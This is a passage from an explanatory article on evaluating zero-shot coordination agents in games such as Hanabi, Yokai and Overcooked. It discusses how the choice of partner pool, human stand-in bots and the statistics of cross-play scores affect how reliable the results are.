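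The larger pool is also biased, since all 104 borrowed agents use the same general type of learning and 74 of them build on SAD. Lucas and Allen warn that a pool can favour agents related to its members, and that scores from different pools are not comparable. Their own agents also build on SAD, but Lucas and Allen doubt that this helped, because SAD itself does poorly in the pool. Rankings also depend on the pool. Among the six algorithms with a score in the last column, SAD + AP is fifth with the full range of other algorithms and second with the three older ones, while SAD + AUX + OP drops from joint second to fifth.

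Off-belief learning later came first again with different partners, the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from human games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced these bots in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. In their tests, a slightly different version of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 with the two-player bots, more than any other method. High-entropy training showed no visible benefit with the AH2AC2 bots, although it adds about nine points when agents from different seeds are paired. When Chirra and colleagues paired agents with the bots, the agents averaged 13.60 without high-entropy training and 11.64 with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

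### Twenty-two versions of Other-Play

Even if developers agree on an algorithm, they will write different code for it. The ideal test would have several teams implement the algorithm independently, which is expensive. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues imitated independent implementations of the Other-Play algorithm in the card game Yokai. They began with three types of neural network and two settings for how varied the moves should be during training, then changed smaller details, such as the number of layers, the initial weights and whether the learning rate falls over time.

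This gave 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds, for 176 policies. The researchers discarded 11 implementations because their average self-play score was below 5. For the other 11, they compared two means:

| Pairing | Mean return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

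Changing the implementation made no visible difference in Yokai. This is compatible with the Any-Play results in Hanabi because the two studies varied different things. In Yokai, both partners had trained with Other-Play, so they had learned to avoid the same kinds of arbitrary code. Most of the Hanabi partners had trained with other algorithms and had no reason to avoid those codes. Inter-seed cross-play can therefore be a good guide to partners trained with the same method and still be a poor guide to partners trained with a different one. Strict zero-shot coordination covers only partners trained with the same method, since it assumes that the developers agreed on one.

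The Yokai result has limits even within that case. One team wrote all 22 versions from the same understanding of what Other-Play requires, while separate teams might disagree about which relabellings count as symmetries. Discarding weak implementations is reasonable, because a developer can notice a poor self-play score before release, but it removed half of the variation that the test was meant to include. The interval for the first mean is also too wide to rule out a loss of a few tenths of a point. Wolski and colleagues tested one algorithm in one game and leave open whether the result holds for off-belief learning.

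There is some reason to doubt that a limited pool of partners can be trusted. Chirra and colleagues tested two versions of off-belief learning that differ in their underlying learning method and number of training rounds. The two versions averaged 23.76 and 24.32 with partners of their own version, but 19.70 and 14.92, respectively, with the AH2AC2 bots.

### Partners with human reaction times

A pool can also be too uniform, which makes a score look more certain than it is. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) shows this with a game in which two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

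Their constrained partners have limits taken from research on human perception and movement. On average, a partner sees the craft 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 to act, and then waits 120 to 150 before starting a new action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner learns to land as well as it can within its limits. Its errors result from those limits, and the researchers do not program any in.

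The other partners came from three standard methods: population-based training (PBT), FCP and ordinary joint training (MARL). Simmons and colleagues trained ten main-engine agents with each of the four kinds of partner, then tested them with 15 partners of each kind. The test partners were new to every agent, with one exception in the MARL pool.

| Agent trained with | Partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Change, with 95% interval |
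|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (23.1 to 125.3) |
| PBT partners | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| FCP partners | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| MARL partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to 5.5) |

Constrained partners are the hardest for every agent, so an agent that starts with them is almost certain to improve. The positive change in the first row therefore does not show that training with constrained partners makes a better agent. When Simmons and colleagues tested the agents with the same unfamiliar partners, the constrained-partner agent was level with the PBT and FCP agents.

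The spread of results matters more for the choice of pool. For every agent, the standard deviation was over 100 points across the 15 constrained partners and between 7 and 29 in the other pools. Dividing by the square root of 15 gives a standard error of at least 26 points for the constrained pool and about 2 to 7 for the others. An evaluator with only an FCP pool would therefore report that the FCP agent averages 280 points, give or take a few. That margin of error applies only to FCP partners, and the same agent averages about 183 with constrained partners.

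People vary even more than the constrained partners do. Twenty people new to the game played it alone, and their average scores had a standard deviation of 211 points, compared with 50 for constrained partners and 8 for unconstrained ones. The constrained partners were closer to people than the unconstrained ones were on 15 of 22 measures of play, including how long they held down the side thrusters. But they were still clearly distinguishable from people, and they corrected a tilt in about 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

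Simmons and colleagues plan a trial in which 100 people will play with all four kinds of agent. The trial had not taken place when they published, so it is still unknown whether agents that do well with constrained partners also do well with people.

### Drawing the partners again

A simple check is to repeat the evaluation with a new sample of partners. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a network that adapts to its partner based on their last five episodes together. The first set of partners in the table came from ZSC-Eval's selection method, which favours variety, and the other two were random samples. The results appear to be for Overcooked's Coordination Ring, where 36 people also played with the agents. BC is an agent that imitates recorded best responses.

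| Method | First set | Second set | Third set | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| BC | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that relative performance is stable and that their results don't depend on the choice of partners. But only BC keeps the same rank, coming last with all three sets of partners. HSP is first with two sets and third with the other, and CooT is third, second and first. The differences among the top three were never clear, since HSP's score with the first set has a standard deviation of 10 points over training runs. The results therefore show that BC is worse than the other methods, but not how the others rank.

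The ranking changes again with human partners. CooT comes first and HSP last, behind BC. The returns are not comparable with the other columns because people played a different number of rounds, but the rankings should be similar if the artificial partners are good substitutes for people. Drawing new samples from the same candidates can show how much the first draw depended on luck, but not whether the candidates resemble people, because every sample comes from those candidates.

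Wang and colleagues also checked that the evaluation partners were not near-copies of the training partners. Across 10,000 game states, the evaluation partners' choices of move differed more, on average, from the training partners' than from a random policy's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random policy gives every move some probability and so is never completely different from any partner. Stronger evidence is that the best response to a training partner usually did badly with an evaluation partner.

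### Stand-ins for people

Many evaluators replace human trials with programs based on human play. The simplest are clones that imitate the play in recorded games, like those Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked.

Clones lack people's ability to recover from the unexpected. Dizdarević and colleagues trained Hanabi clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. The lowest score in the 1,858 two-player human games that the researchers released is 13. A clone that makes one unusual move soon reaches a position that its training games don't cover, and its next move is then little better than a guess. If its partner is an agent being tested, the clone's mistake lowers the agent's score.

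The AH2AC2 bots are an attempt to fix this. Each begins as a clone and then trains by self-play, with a penalty for moves the clone would not choose. This reduced zero scores to at most 0.34% of games. The two-player bots still predict a person's exact move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less than the clones, and they give hints about as often as people do. The researchers keep the bots on a server and allow each registered entry one run of 1,000 games, so developers can't tune an agent to them by trial and error.

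The bots represent little of the variety among players. There are only two for each size of game, and they play well together. The recorded games all follow the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these are a collection of techniques that players mix in different ways, not a single strategy, but the games still exclude beginners and people who have never heard of the conventions. The bots take account of what has happened in the current game, but they do not change their habits over a series of games as a person might. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the bots with people.

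Two bots that stand in for the same community can also give different results. The Will-Hanabi bot also follows the H-group conventions, but off-belief agents do far worse with it than with the AH2AC2 bots. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but an evaluator who used only one of the bots would reach a very different conclusion about how these agents play with H-group players depending on which bot it was.

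In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) split their human data by person. In their game, two players push and carry objects of various shapes and weights through narrow passages. They recorded 36 students playing in pairs and divided the students into two groups with nobody in common. They then trained one agent on each group's recordings and had the two agents play together. Splitting the recordings at random would have put the same person's habits on both sides, so the partner would not really have been unseen.

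The table shows the share of the task that each of two methods completed. The diffusion policy imitates recorded play. BASS also uses more varied training data and predicts what each possible action would do.

| Method | Partner trained on the same group | Partner trained on the other group | 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 32% | 26% | 39% |
| BASS | 35% | 30% | 65% |

Both methods did worse with a partner from the other group, as expected, but better with people than with any artificial partner. People probably made up for some of the agents' mistakes, which a partner trained only on recordings is less able to do. With the stand-ins, the two methods came out in the right order, but the difference between them was 4 percentage points instead of 27.

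The split also hides differences between individuals. The partner is an agent trained on a whole group's recordings, so its score does not show whether one student in the group would have been impossible to work with. And the recordings show how people treat other people. They may be less patient with a clumsy program, or less helpful to it.

### Ten partners and no failures

Suppose an agent passes with every partner in its pool. Let f be the share of future partners with whom it would fail. If the n partners in the pool are independent random draws from the future ones, the chance that none of them exposes a failure is:

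(1 − f)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten partners, the bound is 26%. If the agent would fail with more than 26% of future partners, a pool of ten would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all of them. The first formula also gives the chance that a pool misses a certain type of partner altogether. These are the results for a type that makes up 5% of future partners:

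| Partners in the pool | Upper bound on the failing share, if none fails | Chance of missing a 5% type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 54% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 36 | 8% | 16% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

A pool of 12 is therefore more likely than not to contain no partner of that type. To get the bound below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 partners without a failure. With 20 partners, a single failure raises the bound from 14% to 22%.

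Only partners who could have revealed a failure count toward the bound. In the CooT evaluation, one of the ten Coordination Ring partners earned nothing even with its best response, so it could not reveal a failure. An agent that does well with all nine of the others has a bound of 28% on its failure rate. For an agent that does well with both of the two-player AH2AC2 bots, the bound is 78%, even if the bots are a fair sample of players.

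### More episodes and more pairings

Playing more episodes with the same partners does not lower these bounds. It only makes the result with each partner more accurate. The same is true of a mean. Write σ_P for the standard deviation of the agent's true average across partners, and σ_E for the standard deviation of single episodes with one partner. With n partners and m episodes each:

standard error = √( σ_P²/n + σ_E²/(n · m) )

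The number of episodes appears only in the second term. If σ_P is 30 points and σ_E is 40, ten partners with ten episodes each give a standard error of 10.3. Running 1,000 episodes with each partner lowers it to 9.5, and more episodes cannot take it below that. Using 40 partners with ten episodes each lowers it to 5.1.

A very small margin of error can mean that it was calculated over episodes instead of agents. Lucas and Allen give the same-algorithm mean for SAD + AUX as 17.7 ± 0.01 and attribute their small errors to the number of games. Hu and colleagues, whose 12 agents were among those Lucas and Allen borrowed, gave 17.65 ± 0.69. The ± 0.69 is closer to the uncertainty about the algorithm, because the ± 0.01 reflects only how precisely these particular agents were measured.

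Cross-play matrices add a further complication, because the same agent appears in many cells. Suppose that the score of agents i and j is:

XP(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is how well agent i gets on with partners in general, and eᵢⱼ is how well these two suit each other in particular. If agent i is generally incompatible, aᵢ lowers every score in its row and column, so those scores are not independent evidence. With S agents, the mean over all S(S − 1)/2 pairs has a variance of:

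4σ_a²/S + 2σ_e²/(S(S − 1))

The usual calculation instead takes the variance of one pair, 2σ_a² + σ_e², and divides it by the number of pairs. If all the variation comes from the agents' general compatibility, the resulting variance is too small by a factor of S − 1. With 12 agents, the standard error is too small by a factor of √11, or about 3.3.

The remedy that Forkel and colleagues recommend, using each agent in only one pairing, makes the ordinary standard error valid. The variance of the mean over these disjoint pairs is:

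4σ_a²/S + 2σ_e²/S

The first term is the same as for the full matrix, so disjoint pairs lose no precision if the variation comes from agents that are generally good or bad. They do lose precision if the variation comes from clashes between particular pairs, because 12 agents form only six disjoint pairs, compared with 66 pairs in the full matrix.

Wolski and colleagues used disjoint pairs in Yokai, but each seed still met one partner from every other implementation and so appears in ten of the pairings between implementations. Because these pairings share seeds, the interval for their mean, 4.75 to 4.94, may be too narrow.

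Simmons and colleagues kept all their pairings but changed the calculation. They averaged the episodes of each pairing, then repeatedly resampled whole training runs and whole partners to see how much the mean moved. They say resampling single episodes would have made the intervals several times too narrow.

### A pool from the wrong source

All of these formulas assume that the pool is a random sample of the partners the agent will meet, which is not true of any of the artificial pools. For example, if 300 agents trained with off-belief learning all played well with a new agent trained the same way, the bound on the share of failing partners would be below 1%. That bound would apply only to further off-belief agents, not to the other algorithms' agents, with whom off-belief agents average 5.2 points out of 25.

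Suppose a share g of future partners are of kinds that the pool's source never produces, and let b be the bound calculated from the pool. Since the agent might fail with all the missing kinds, the most that anyone can conclude is:

failing share ≤ (1 − g) · b + g

With 20 partners and no failures, b is 14%. If g is 30%, the limit is 40%. Adding partners from the same source shrinks b but not g, so the limit cannot fall below 30%, however many are added. The evaluator also cannot estimate g from the pool, because the missing partners are not in it.

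Partners from the same source also tend to fail together. If 20 partners come from four training methods, and those from the same method behave alike, the pool may be little more informative than four partners. The bound would then be closer to 53% than to 14%.

Choosing partners for their variety reduces this repetition but breaks the assumption in another way. A selection method that favours unusual partners will include them more often than they occur in use, so an agent that fails with a quarter of the pool might fail with a much smaller share of future partners, or a larger one. The same applies to programs that search for bad partners. Chirra and colleagues make a similar objection to held-out pools in general, that partners can be varied and new to the agent without resembling those it will meet. They therefore limited their own tests of this kind to bots connected with human play.

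An evaluator can at least find out how much the source of partners matters by using several sources and reporting the results for each separately, as Simmons and colleagues did. The sample size is then the number of sources, which is usually very small. An agent that passes with partners from four sources could still fail with partners from up to 53% of sources, and even that bound holds only if the four were drawn at random from the sources of its future partners.
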